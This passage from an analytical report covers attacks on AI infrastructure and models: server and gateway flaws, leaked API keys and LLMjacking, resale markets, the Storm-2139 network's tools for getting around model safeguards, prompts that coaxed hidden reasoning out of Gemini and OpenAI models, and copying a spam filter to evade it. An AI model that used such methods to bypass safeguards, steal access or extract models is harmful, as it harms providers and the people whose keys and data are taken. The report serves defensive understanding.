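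A password doesn't protect an API if a flaw lets people bypass it or take over the server. Triton Inference Server is a free NVIDIA program that companies use to run many kinds of model. Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* describes three flaws that an outsider without an account could combine to take control of the server. An error message revealed the name of a private area of memory, and another feature let callers name an area of memory to use without checking that it belonged to them. Together, these mistakes let a caller read and change the server's private data.

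An attacker who controlled the server could steal its models, read the data that other people sent to them, alter their answers and attack the rest of the network. Wiz, a cloud security company, reported the flaws on May 15, 2025, and NVIDIA released a fix on August 4. The same round of fixes covered more than a dozen flaws in Triton, according to SecurityWeek's *Nvidia Triton Vulnerabilities Pose Big Risk to AI Models*. Another flaw, which might let an attacker run commands on the server, followed in September. The vulnerability database GCVE (2025) rates that flaw's potential technical impact as total and lists no known exploitation. Wiz's account of the first three flaws also describes only possible attacks.

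A fix protects only the servers whose owners install it. Roughly 1,000 of the 12,269 Ollama servers that LeakIX found were running versions with a serious flaw known since 2024. The problem is larger with n8n, a program for automating office tasks that stores the passwords and keys of every service it connects. Censys found 113,926 n8n servers on the internet and could read the version number on 89% of them. About 77,000 of those, or 76%, ran a version with at least one critical flaw, though some may be safe because their settings switch off the affected feature.

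Attackers have broken into related AI software. Microsoft (2026) investigated three cases, including one involving Kestra, a program that runs automated workflows. Microsoft is highly confident that the attackers used a flaw to skip the login. The attackers then searched neighbouring programs for secrets and used the machine to mine cryptocurrency.

Another case involved RAGFlow, a program that uses a language model to answer questions from a company's documents. The attackers altered it to send them a copy of any model API key that someone entered. Microsoft concluded that they mainly wanted keys, even though they controlled a program built to search documents. A key is easy to use or sell, but someone has to read documents to find out whether they are valuable.

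### API keys in public code

A program needs an API key to call a model over the internet, and the quickest way to supply one is to write it into the code. If the programmer later publishes the code, the key is published too. Deleting the key from the current version often doesn't help, because public code sites usually keep earlier versions. Anyone who finds the key can use it until the owner cancels it or it expires, unless the provider also checks where the calls come from.

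The thief's queries reach the provider under the victim's name, so the victim gets the bill. This practice is called LLMjacking. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) reports that it has cost victims hundreds of thousands of dollars and that underground markets trade in the credentials. In some cases, fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day (Sugue, 2026, *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*). The victims included banks or other financial firms, retailers, and technology and transport companies on at least three continents. These figures cover stolen credentials and hijacked sessions in general, so they don't show how many of the keys came from public code.

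At the hypothetical price of $10 per million tokens used earlier, $100,000 would buy 10 billion tokens, two and a half times the 4 billion in the example training set for a copy. Cost therefore does little to limit a copier who uses other people's keys, although the victim will probably notice a bill that size within days. A thief who spread the same queries over a hundred keys would add only $1,000 to each bill.

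A stolen key for a public chatbot gives the thief the same access as an ordinary customer, plus any fine-tuned models or files that the victim keeps in the account. The retailer's key to the bank's fraud model is more useful to a fraudster, because the bank doesn't let the public query that model. If the retailer's programmers published their checkout code with the key in it, an outsider could send invented orders to the bank without breaking into either company. The bank could prevent this by accepting the key only from the retailer's own servers.

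Sometimes a key is public because it is an example. LiteLLM is a gateway, a program that connects a company's software to the AI providers it uses. The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways* (2026) reports that Wiz found 3,074 of these gateways on the internet, 294 of which accepted an example administrator key. Their owners had presumably never replaced it. The key gave access to the provider keys stored in the gateways, and in tests it could also be used to reach the owner's cloud account.

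### Gateways that hold many keys

A company that uses several AI providers may not want to give every program a key for each provider. It can instead use a gateway, which receives all the programs' queries at one address and forwards them with the right provider's key. The gateway can also issue its own keys to staff, with a spending limit for each team. This is safer than handing out the providers' keys, but an intruder who controls the gateway can get all the providers' keys at once.

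On March 24, 2026, attackers published two altered versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the added code appears to have searched each machine for database passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets, and sent them to a web address that only looked like LiteLLM's. NHS Digital warned that the code ran whenever anyone used Python in the same environment, even if they never opened LiteLLM.

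The attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran automatically on its code. According to *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), someone had tampered with Trivy, and LiteLLM ran the altered version because it had not fixed which version to use. The scanner shared an environment with the steps that publish new releases, and that environment contained long-lived passwords for PyPI. Dholakia and Jaff, who run LiteLLM, believe the attackers took those passwords and used them to upload their own versions of LiteLLM. The security firm Integrity360 attributes the attack to TeamPCP, a group motivated by money.

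Accounts differ on how long the altered versions were available. LiteLLM says they were available for about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC, until PyPI blocked them, while NHS Digital says the block came at 13:38, almost three hours after the upload. According to Integrity360, LiteLLM gets over 95 million downloads a month, or about 2,200 a minute. That rate would mean about 88,000 downloads in 40 minutes or about 390,000 in three hours. The number of victims must be lower, since many of those downloads would have been of older versions and one machine may download the package repeatedly. LiteLLM advised anyone who had installed or upgraded the package before 16:00 that day to check, which suggests it did not want to rely on the 40-minute figure.

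The response was also slow to reach users. *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), by FutureSearch, the company that first reported the attack to PyPI, notes that by 13:03 someone using the owner's account had closed the public warning on LiteLLM's code page and hundreds of bots were flooding it with spam. Customers who used LiteLLM's official ready-made package of the gateway were not affected, because it specifies the exact version of everything it installs.

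Many of the victims may not have run a gateway. Other AI tools install LiteLLM as a dependency, so a programmer could have lost keys through a package they had never heard of. The effect is the same as publishing the keys by accident, and LiteLLM told everyone affected to replace every secret on the machine.

Microsoft's third case was a break-in at one company's LiteLLM gateway. Microsoft thinks the attackers probably combined two flaws, one to get past the login check and another to run commands. They collected the providers' keys, the gateway's master key and the password to its database, then used that password to copy the records of models and of the keys issued to staff. They also mined cryptocurrency and set up a way to return.

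If the bank ran its fraud model behind such a gateway, these records could include the model's address and a key to it. An intruder who got this far could query several models, including any internal ones, but might have no easy way to reach their weights, which would normally be on a different machine.

### Querying compared with direct theft

The value of query access to an intruder depends on what else they can reach:

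| What the intruder controls | What they can take directly | What queries could add |
|---|---|---|
| One API key | The model's answers, and perhaps files in the account | A copy of the model, or inferences about its training data |
| A gateway | Keys and addresses for several models | The same, for each model behind the gateway |
| The server that runs the model | The weights, and the queries of other users | Inferences about the training data |
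| The database of training records | The records | A copy of the model |

Taking a model's weights is much quicker than collecting its answers. One of the models LeakIX found, a version of Llama 3.3, took up 42 GB of memory. A file of that size would take under six minutes to copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. A model with 671 billion weights, stored at one byte each, would take about an hour and a half. At the limit of 100 tokens a second mentioned earlier, collecting enough answers to make a copy would take more than a year, and the copy would only approximate the original.

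Distillation is still easier to hide than copying the weights directly. A large file stands out when it leaves a server that normally sends short replies, and a company can cap how much data leaves the server, as RAND recommends. Answers to queries look like normal traffic. An intruder who controls a busy internal program might therefore collect answers for weeks even though a faster method exists. This would make most sense against a company that guards its weights closely but doesn't monitor the queries its own programs send. None of this matters for the bank's original logistic regression, which takes only a few dozen queries to copy.

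The attackers in Microsoft's three cases seem to have had simpler aims. They sought keys, computing power and continued access, which they could use or sell immediately. A copy of one bank's fraud model would interest only a few buyers, who would have to know what it was and trust the seller.

Stealing the weights doesn't usually give an intruder the training data. The server that runs the bank's model doesn't need to store the investigation files, so someone who takes only the weights still has to infer what the files contained. They can do this on their own computer, without a query limit or a log that the bank can inspect. Jayaraman and Evans found that access to the weights also improves some inferences for attackers who know little about the population. But the thief would still get only a probability that the bank had investigated a particular customer, whereas an intruder who reached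 the investigation database could look up the customer's name.

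## Public APIs, the trade in access and organised crime

When the bank opens its fraud model to the public, an attacker no longer has to break in. Anyone can sign up, enter payments and read the scores, and someone copying the model looks to the bank like a customer with a lot of payments to check.

The bank also knows much less about its users. It hired the clerk and signed a contract with the retailer, so it could dismiss the clerk or sue the retailer. A member of the public may give only an email address and a card number, and one person can open 20 accounts under different names. Each account then sends a twentieth of the queries, which may be no more than a busy shop would send. Even if the bank identifies the person behind the accounts, they may live in a country where it can't realistically sue them.

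### When an attack pays

For someone who wants money, an attack pays when the chance of success times the value of the result exceeds the cost of access plus the cost of the queries:

$$pV > C + nc$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success, $V$ is what the result is worth to the attacker, $C$ is the cost of getting access, $n$ is the number of queries, and $c$ is the price per query.

To illustrate with made-up prices, suppose a gang of fraudsters wants to copy the bank's neural network and plans to send 200,000 queries, nearly twice as many as Tramèr and colleagues needed to copy a small network from labels alone. The bank charges $0.002 per query and allows each account 10,000 queries a day, so the gang opens 20 accounts at $5 each and finishes in a day.

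| | Public API | Intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 20 × $5 = $100 | $50,000 |
| Queries | 200,000 × $0.002 = $400 | None that the gang pays for |
| Total | $500 | $50,000 |
| Chance of success needed if the copy is worth $20,000 | 2.5% | Cannot pay |

The gang could fail 99 times through the API for less than the cost of one intrusion. Breaking in still makes sense if the gang wants more than a copy, because an intruder might also reach the customer database. If both methods had a 50% chance of success, the API would bring an expected profit of $9,500, and the intrusion would bring more only if a successful one yielded over $119,000.

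The inequality leaves out losses from punishment, which would be added to the right-hand side. A clerk who gets caught may lose a job and face prosecution, while a gang in another country may lose only its $5 accounts.

Public access helps less with training-data inference, because most strangers don't have the payment records they would need. Criminals who have stolen or bought such records are an exception.

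### Who sells access

The gang in this example opened its own accounts, but for well-known language models it could buy access from someone else, often for less than the provider charges.

The largest market serves China, where Anthropic and OpenAI don't offer their models. A developer there can pay a transfer station in yuan and direct their software to its server instead of the provider's. The station forwards each query through one of its own accounts and returns the answer. *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region* (Markovic, 2026) explains that the provider sees only the station, so it can't tell who the users are or where they live.

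Lenhard (2026), in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, describes a supply chain with four layers:

| Layer | What it does |
|---|---|
| Card and account merchants | Sell accounts registered in bulk, and virtual payment cards that pass US and European billing checks |
| Account pools | Combine dozens or hundreds of accounts behind one interface and replace those that the provider bans |
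| Transfer stations | Sell access to the pool, with billing and customer support in Chinese |
| Buyers | Mostly developers and small companies that want cheap AI, and some that want training data |

Many operators run both a pool and a station, but according to Qian's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, few run the whole chain, which makes the market hard to shut down. A provider can ban a station's accounts, but the merchants who supplied them and the customers who want them remain.

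There are many stations, though estimates depend on how people count. Markovic reports that the security company Team Cymru confirmed 10,867 of them in eight days of scanning data and later found more than 80,000. These figures count servers, and one business may run many. The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* describes the trade on a smaller scale. An occupant of one ordinary Beijing office building said that six of its roughly 30 tenants sold access to Claude and other models.

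Customers don't have to reveal much about themselves when they pay. In *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026), Chainalysis surveyed 100 such services and found that 40 accepted cryptocurrency, mainly kinds pegged to the dollar. It also found that payments from wallets it suspects are Chinese rose in the days after American companies released new models. The rise could come from companies that want to copy the new models or from programmers who want to try them, and Chainalysis acknowledges that its data can't confirm the cause.

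### Why access is so cheap

According to Qian, access usually sells for about a tenth of the official price. Lenhard found median discounts of 94.1% to 97.8% at the ten cheapest of 49 services. One package offered $3,333 worth of access to Anthropic's models for 425 yuan, or roughly $60. At a tenth of the official price, the 4 billion tokens in the earlier training-set example would cost $4,000 instead of $40,000.

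Some of the discount comes from ordinary arbitrage. Sellers collect the free credit that providers give to new accounts, resell other people's unused allowance, or divide one flat-rate subscription among several customers. Others pay with stolen cards, or pay and later ask the bank to reverse the charge. Qian thinks it is hard to verify how much of the supply is stolen, so it would be wrong to treat every transfer station as organised crime. But reselling access breaks the providers' terms, and most stations haven't registered under China's rules for AI services.

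Access is also sold in English, though the Chinese market seems to be much larger. The identity-management company Okta examined a service called Poison Claude, which advertises access at 5% to 15% of the official price and openly attributes the low price to accounts with free cloud credit. A configuration mistake revealed that it had 881 users, 872 of them active. Okta found more than half a dozen such services on criminal forums and messaging apps.

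Providers have tried to make it harder for sellers to open accounts under false identities. In April 2026, Anthropic began asking some users for a government-issued photo ID and a live selfie. Qian reports that sellers can respond with AI-generated documents or by recruiting real people in Africa and Latin America to pass the check. The evidence about recruiters comes from informal conversations and desk research. In an earlier black market, iris scans from people in Cambodia and Kenya sold for under $30.

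If a verified identity added $30 to the price of each account, the gang copying the bank's model would pay $700 for its 20 accounts and $1,100 in total. This is more than twice the original cost, but only about 2% of the cost of the intrusion. An identity check would do more to stop a curious individual, who has to show their own face, than a group that can pay to use other people's identities.

### What the buyer gets

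A buyer of resold access can't see which model answered a query, and a reseller can save money by using a cheaper one. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared resold access with the official APIs. They identified 17 resellers, which they call shadow APIs, and the resellers' addresses appeared in the code of 187 research papers. Anonymous individuals ran 15 of the services, and four of the 17 had closed by the time the researchers finished writing.

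The researchers tested 24 endpoints, each offering a particular model, at three of the most popular services. They used a fingerprinting method that asks a model a set of questions and compares the style of its answers with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 failed, and three more gave answers noticeably different from the official model's. Fingerprinting is probabilistic, so a failure is evidence that the reseller swapped the model but doesn't prove it. The results also provide little evidence about the 14 services that the researchers didn't test.

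The loss of quality could be severe. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% correctly through the official API and only about 37% through each of the three resellers. A programmer might accept a somewhat worse assistant at a tenth of the price, but someone who buys answers to train a copy could spend the whole budget imitating the wrong model. In the inequality, a reseller reduces both the cost of the attack and its chance of success. Checking the reseller once isn't enough because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, it can change the model later.

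The reseller can also keep every prompt and answer, because they all pass through its server. Records of programmers using a coding assistant would make good training data, since they contain real problems and often show whether the solution worked. Some Chinese developers told Qian that selling access is just a way to attract customers and that the profit comes from the records. This would help explain prices that free credit alone can't, but nobody has verified that operators sell the records systematically, or to whom.

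If they do, a reseller can collect a teacher model's answers while its customers pay for the queries. The provider would find this very hard to detect, because the queries come from thousands of people doing ordinary work. If the reseller swaps in a cheaper model, its records will also contain that model's answers, and only the reseller, not whoever buys the records, will know which ones they are.

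The records can also reveal far more about people than a membership test would. A prompt may contain a company's source code or a user's medical question in full, and some Chinese developers warn that leaked prompts could be used for fraud and blackmail.

Team Cymru found that 17 relays in one US group were in direct contact with Anthropic's API. They sent it 58 times as much data as they got back (about 81 GB against 1.4 GB). Markovic notes that the volume of uploads could fit large-scale automated querying, but the researchers couldn't read the queries.

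The ratio looks more like coding than distillation. A coding assistant sends large parts of a project with each request and gets back a few changed lines, whereas a copier usually wants short questions and long answers. At about four characters per token, 1.4 GB of uncompressed text would be about 350 million tokens, less than a tenth of the 4 billion in the earlier example. But these figures cover only 17 of more than 10,000 relays. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the US government accuses Chinese companies of distilling American models by spreading millions of requests over many accounts and platforms. Those companies may use relays outside these 17.

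### Stealing the use of a model

Resellers also sell stolen access. This theft, called LLMjacking, lets the thief use a model but does not provide a copy of it. When the owner cancels the key, the thief keeps only the answers already received.

The best-documented case involves a network that Microsoft calls Storm-2139. According to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*, Microsoft discovered in late July 2024 that someone was using its customers' keys to generate illicit content. The thieves had collected the keys from public websites and used them to access OpenAI's models on Microsoft's Azure cloud service.

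Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the network into three groups. Creators wrote tools for getting around the models' safeguards, and providers adapted these tools and sold them with stolen access, often at several price levels. Users paid partly for output that the safeguards would have blocked on a legitimate account, and they generated prohibited images, many of them non-consensual sexual images of celebrities.

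Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a Virginia court in December 2024. In February 2025, it named four defendants, in Iran, the UK, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft's amended complaint alleges that the defendant in Iran controlled stolen Azure keys and the code for one of the tools. An American court probably can't make him pay damages, but it did let Microsoft seize a website that the network depended on.

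After the seizure, some of the people involved published personal information about Microsoft's lawyers, while others wrote to the lawyers to blame fellow members. One message described a service with more than 3,500 users, though its sender may have wanted to make rivals look worse. Microsoft said it was preparing criminal referrals and had found two more members in the US, whom it didn't name. So legal action can reach a network's infrastructure and some of its members, even if others are out of reach. But the case took one of the world's largest companies months to investigate, and a bank might not go to that trouble over a copied fraud model.

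A year later, criminals were searching for access more systematically. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) describes a campaign that the security company Pillar Security observed with decoy servers. The decoys recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, an average of 972 a day according to Techzine. One set of machines looked for exposed AI servers, a second tested whether those servers worked, and a marketplace called silver.inc sold access to more than 30 AI providers. The cloud security company Sysdig reports that the marketplace operated through Telegram and Discord and took PayPal and cryptocurrency.

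Hackread's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* puts the seller's prices at 40% to 60% below the official ones. That is much more than transfer stations charge, which is odd because the seller's main expense is finding access to steal. Perhaps the customers were different, or had no easy way to compare prices. Transfer stations may also charge less because they make money by swapping models or keeping records.

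Attackers also target resellers. Many resellers run free gateway programs called One API and New API, which also have legitimate users. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported in February that attackers regularly steal keys from these programs. Several thieves may therefore hold the same keys and sell access to different customers, while the account's owner would see only a higher bill.

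### What criminals use it for

Other criminals want to use the model in their own work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes suspected members of ShinyHunters, a group that steals companies' data and threatens to publish it. One of them downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and scanned their code for passwords and keys.

In several of the group's break-ins, the attackers also stole the victim's AI keys. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain, and to work on a website that sold stolen payment cards. The key saved them money and would have made their queries look like the victim's, but they only wanted the model's help with hacking and programming.

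Anthropic also reports that the attackers took millions of payment card records and hundreds of thousands of national identity numbers from one technology company. A gang could use records like these to test whether particular people were in a bank's training data, but it would have little reason to, since it could immediately sell the card records or demand a ransom for them.

Some malicious software now queries a commercial model while it runs, to get what it needs at that point instead of carrying everything with it (Fishbein, 2026, *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference*). This software needs lasting access, so its developers benefit from a supply of replaceable accounts. The May 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reports that attackers now get anonymous access to premium models through professional intermediaries and automated sign-ups,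 and use free trials to reduce the cost.

Criminals could avoid depending on a provider if they had a capable model of their own. The sellers of Xanthorox, a toolkit available on underground forums, advertised it as a custom, privately hosted AI that could write malicious software and phishing messages. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that it ran on several commercial AI products, including Google's Gemini, joined together with free software. Google then disabled the accounts and projects it had linked to Xanthorox.

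The claim to be independent probably helped sales. A customer who plans a crime would rather not send the details to Google, and a private model would keep working if Google closed an account. The sellers used Gemini itself rather than trying to build a private model by training a free one on Gemini's answers. Google's researchers say that criminals in general struggle to develop their own models and rely on established ones.

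Renting a model is usually better than copying it for someone who just wants good answers. Renting costs little, takes no expertise in training models, and gives access to the newest version as soon as it comes out. A copy would cost more at the start, perform worse and become outdated. Its main advantage would be that nobody could monitor it or switch it off, but criminals can already get that from free, downloadable models.

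### Copying a filter to test against

Criminals have a better reason to copy a model that is meant to stop them. A fraudster wants to know which payments a bank's model will let through, and a spammer which emails will pass a filter. With a private copy, they can try as many variations as they like without the owner seeing any of them.

But a fraudster with access to the bank's public API could test payments on the real model, which would avoid any errors in the copy. Whether a copy is worthwhile depends on how many tests the fraudster needs and how likely the bank is to notice them. At $0.002 each, 1,000 tests would cost $2, far less than the $500 for a copy, but ten million would cost $20,000. A long run of payments that score just above and just below the cut-off might also make the bank suspicious.

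A copy is more useful to a fraudster when there is no public API, because each test of the bank's model through the retailer's shop requires a real order, perhaps with a stolen card that stops working after one refusal. But if each order cost $5, the 200,000 queries for a copy would cost $1 million, so the fraudster would need a way to copy the model with far fewer queries.

The copy also has to be accurate on payments designed to get past the bank's model, but Jagielski and colleagues found that copies are much less reliable on inputs designed to fool the original. A fraudster would therefore still need to test the most promising payments on the real model, and would also have to update the copy when the bank retrains its model.

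The best-known demonstration targeted an email filter made by the security company Proofpoint. The filter wrote its model's scores into each email's headers, which are technical lines that mail programs normally hide. In 2019, the security researchers Will Pearce and Nick Landers collected these scores and used them to train a copy of the model. They examined the copy to find which words raised or lowered a score, then wrote emails that the real filter scored more favourably.

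The public catalogue of software flaws lists the problem as CVE-2019-20634, with the delivery of malicious emails as its consequence. The researchers didn't need the filter's weights, its training data or an API account, because the scores came back with the emails. If the filter hadn't returned its scores, the only label available to them would have been whether an email had arrived.

Researchers did this work, and it is not evidence that spammers had done the same. Documented cases of criminals copying a model are very hard to find. Storm-2139, the marketplace in Operation Bizarre Bazaar, the suspected ShinyHunters members and Xanthorox all used or sold access to other people's models. In 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group saw frequent attempts to extract Google's models, but it attributed them to private companies and researchers around the world.

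Those reports are good evidence about large language models, because Google and Anthropic can search their own records and have an interest in publicising what they find. They are much weaker evidence about fraud and spam filters, which belong mostly to banks and security companies. A bank whose fraud model had been copied would probably see only that more fraudulent payments were getting through, which could also happen because fraudsters had improved by trial and error. If the bank did discover the copy, it would have little reason to announce it.

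## Competitors who train on a rival's public API

A competing AI developer has better reasons to copy a language model than a criminal does. It already has the chips and staff to train a student model on a rival's answers, it can sell the result, and it avoids the work of developing the copied abilities itself. It can usually get those answers by opening an account.

There is much more evidence about competitors than about curious clerks or fraudsters, but nearly all of it comes from American companies that accuse Chinese rivals of copying them and from a US government that wants to stay ahead of China in AI. Outsiders can't inspect the companies' records, though they can check whether the accusations are consistent with known dates and with one another.

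### The accusations of February 2026

On February 12, 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against Google's Gemini model. Gemini reasons before it answers but normally shows users only a summary of its reasoning, and the senders tried to make it write out the full trace. The prompts covered a wide variety of tasks, which suggested to Google that the senders wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognised the attack in real time and protected the traces.

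Google didn't name the senders. It attributed extraction attempts in general to companies and researchers, who could be anyone from a student writing a paper to a company building a rival product. In 2025, it saw no direct attacks on frontier models (the most advanced ones) by the state-backed hacking groups it tracks. This makes copying look more like commercial activity than an intelligence operation, although a government may know what a company is doing without sending its own hackers.

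Anthropic did name companies, eleven days later. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes over 16 million exchanges, each consisting of a prompt and its answer, to three Chinese AI developers that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, rewording of politically sensitive questions |
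| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Use of tools, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, interpreting images |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of tools |

MiniMax accounts for nearly four-fifths of the total, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, for less than 1%. But some of DeepSeek's exchanges may have been unusually valuable, because DeepSeek used them to have Claude grade answers against a list of criteria. Reinforcement learning requires a way to judge each of the student's attempts.

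Anthropic said it had high confidence in all three attributions. It relied on internet addresses, on metadata (the technical details that accompany a request) and in some cases on other companies that had seen the same activity. Anthropic used the metadata to trace requests to particular researchers at DeepSeek and to match others with the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. The timing of MiniMax's queries fitted the company's published product plans. If Anthropic has described this evidence accurately, it is hard to explain innocently. But the announcement only describes the records, so outsiders cannot check what they contain.

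Anthropic found the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic banned the accounts it identified, but according to Just Security, others replaced them within hours.

### Larger numbers by September

In late June, Anthropic accused the Chinese technology group Alibaba of the "largest known distillation attack" on its models, according to *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026). *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the alleged attack involved 28.8 million exchanges over six weeks, through 25,000 accounts. That is about 27 exchanges per account per day, no more than an ordinary programmer might send.

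Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) raises the figure for Alibaba to over 151 million, for a longer period, and accuses seven Chinese companies in all. It gives counts for five of them:

| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
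| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

On an average day in July, DeepSeek sent more than five times as many requests as Anthropic had attributed to it in total in February. Some of the increase may reflect improvements in Anthropic's tools for recognising such traffic.

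These counts overstate the number of examples the companies collected for training. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' questions to Claude and returned its answers as if their own models had written them. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests this way in one ten-day period. It kept at least some of the exchanges for training, but each one also served a customer. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up data it had already collected, and Alibaba also used Claude to help with its research and internal software.

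Even a small fraction of the total would be a lot of training data. DeepSeek used 800,000 examples to distill R1 into six smaller models, and Alibaba's exchanges total almost 190 times that number. Anthropic also says that in its own experiments, distillation produced significant gains with fewer exchanges than these companies collected.

The forwarding also exposed the customers. People who thought they were using a Chinese model were sending their questions to an American company, and Anthropic's investigators found working passwords and company documents in those questions. One DeepSeek customer was handling data from an agency linked to Russia's Ministry of Defence. According to Anthropic, Xiaomi replayed its users' saved conversations through Claude to make training data, but didn't pass Claude's answers on to them.

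Anthropic describes how the two remaining companies got their data but doesn't count their exchanges. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. MiniMax used a shell company to set up a reseller that sold access only to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Anthropic infers that MiniMax did this to collect customers' conversations. If this is right, the suspicion that some resellers make money from their customers' records is correct in at least these cases.

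### A government list that doesn't fit the dates

In September, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI made the broadest accusation. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), they say that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely" with the Chinese government's awareness. This is a weaker claim than saying the government directed the extraction, and it is compatible with Google's finding about state hackers.

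Five of the six companies the agencies name also appear in Anthropic's September report. The exception is StepFun, and Anthropic's report also names Xiaomi and SenseTime. The overlap somewhat supports both lists, but probably less than it seems to, because the agencies may partly be repeating what companies such as Anthropic told them. Anthropic said in February that it was sharing technical evidence with the authorities.

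The agencies' most specific claims are about DeepSeek. They say that between late 2024 and mid-2025, it distilled twelve American models to train its own R1 and V3. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, so only models that were available by then could have helped to train the original versions. Ten of the twelve have clear release dates:

| American model on the list | Public release | Before R1? |
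|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Yes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Yes |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | Spring 2025 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | No |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | No |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | No |

The other two entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", are not exact OpenAI model names. They probably refer to GPT-4o mini, released in July 2024, or to the mini and nano versions of GPT-4.1, released in April 2025. At least eight of the twelve models therefore came out too late for DeepSeek to have used them to train the R1 release that made it famous.

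The agencies may have meant later versions. DeepSeek updated V3 in March 2025 and R1 in May, and it released V3.1 and V3.2 later that year. If so, DeepSeek could have used Claude 3.7 to help train the May version of R1, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to help train V3.2. But Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all came out after the middle of 2025, when the distillation supposedly ended, so either the period or part of the list must be wrong.

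This matters because R1 is the main example in the argument that Chinese developers depend on American ones. R1 was notable for its reasoning, but the two models on the list that clearly came before it, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, are not reasoning models. The list therefore does little to explain how R1 learned to reason. Even so, DeepSeek may well have trained on answers from OpenAI's models. According to Just Security, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had written code to access American models.

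Another odd entry in the list for Moonshot is GPT-oss-20b, a model that OpenAI released for anyone to download, under a licence that lets them build on it. Moonshot wouldn't have needed an OpenAI account to use it, let alone a false one.

The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the data DeepSeek acquired through distillation. DeepSeek said in its V3 technical report that the figure covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research and experiments, so it isn't the whole cost of developing the model, with or without distillation. The API bill may have been small. At the hypothetical price used earlier, the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic counted in February would have cost $7,500 if each answer was 5,000 tokens long.

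The advisory is good evidence that the US government believes these six companies have distilled American models, but it is a much less reliable guide to which model was trained on which other model's outputs. The agencies' recommendations for how AI companies can detect and hinder such campaigns don't depend on the disputed dates.

### OpenAI and Moonshot

On September 30, OpenAI accused Moonshot of distilling its models on a wide scale (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). OpenAI reported much smaller numbers than Anthropic did. *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI first noticed a little suspicious activity on July 1. On July 24 and 25, it saw 16,000 requests from 4,000 users that fitted the same pattern. By July 28, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000, and OpenAI says it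 stopped the operation completely that day.

The operators found a way to make OpenAI's models output some of their normally hidden reasoning. They didn't get into OpenAI's databases or other users' stored conversations. OpenAI banned the accounts, fixed the flaw, and told other developers about it because it believes their models have the same weakness.

The 15,000 users averaged four requests each over two days, so the activity stood out only when their requests were viewed together. But grouping accounts by what they ask for doesn't show who controls them. OpenAI said it wasn't clear whether all the activity was connected, and it attributed only a "core cluster" to people working on behalf of Moonshot, so it would be wrong to count all 15,000 users as Moonshot's.

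OpenAI published no technical evidence for this attribution, and told CyberScoop that it wouldn't share more "for security reasons". This can be reasonable, since explaining how a company recognised an account also tells the account's owner what to change. But Anthropic gave readers more in February, when it at least described the kinds of evidence it had.

Anthropic's September report provides some support for OpenAI's accusation, because in it Anthropic accuses Moonshot of recovering hidden reasoning from Claude in a similar way over the same summer. However, Anthropic accuses DeepSeek of the same thing, and outside researchers reported a similar flaw in OpenAI's models in August, so the method alone doesn't show that Moonshot was responsible. The accusation is plausible, mainly because several organisations have now accused Moonshot, but OpenAI's announcement adds little that anyone else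 can check.

### Could Moonshot have copied Fable in two weeks?

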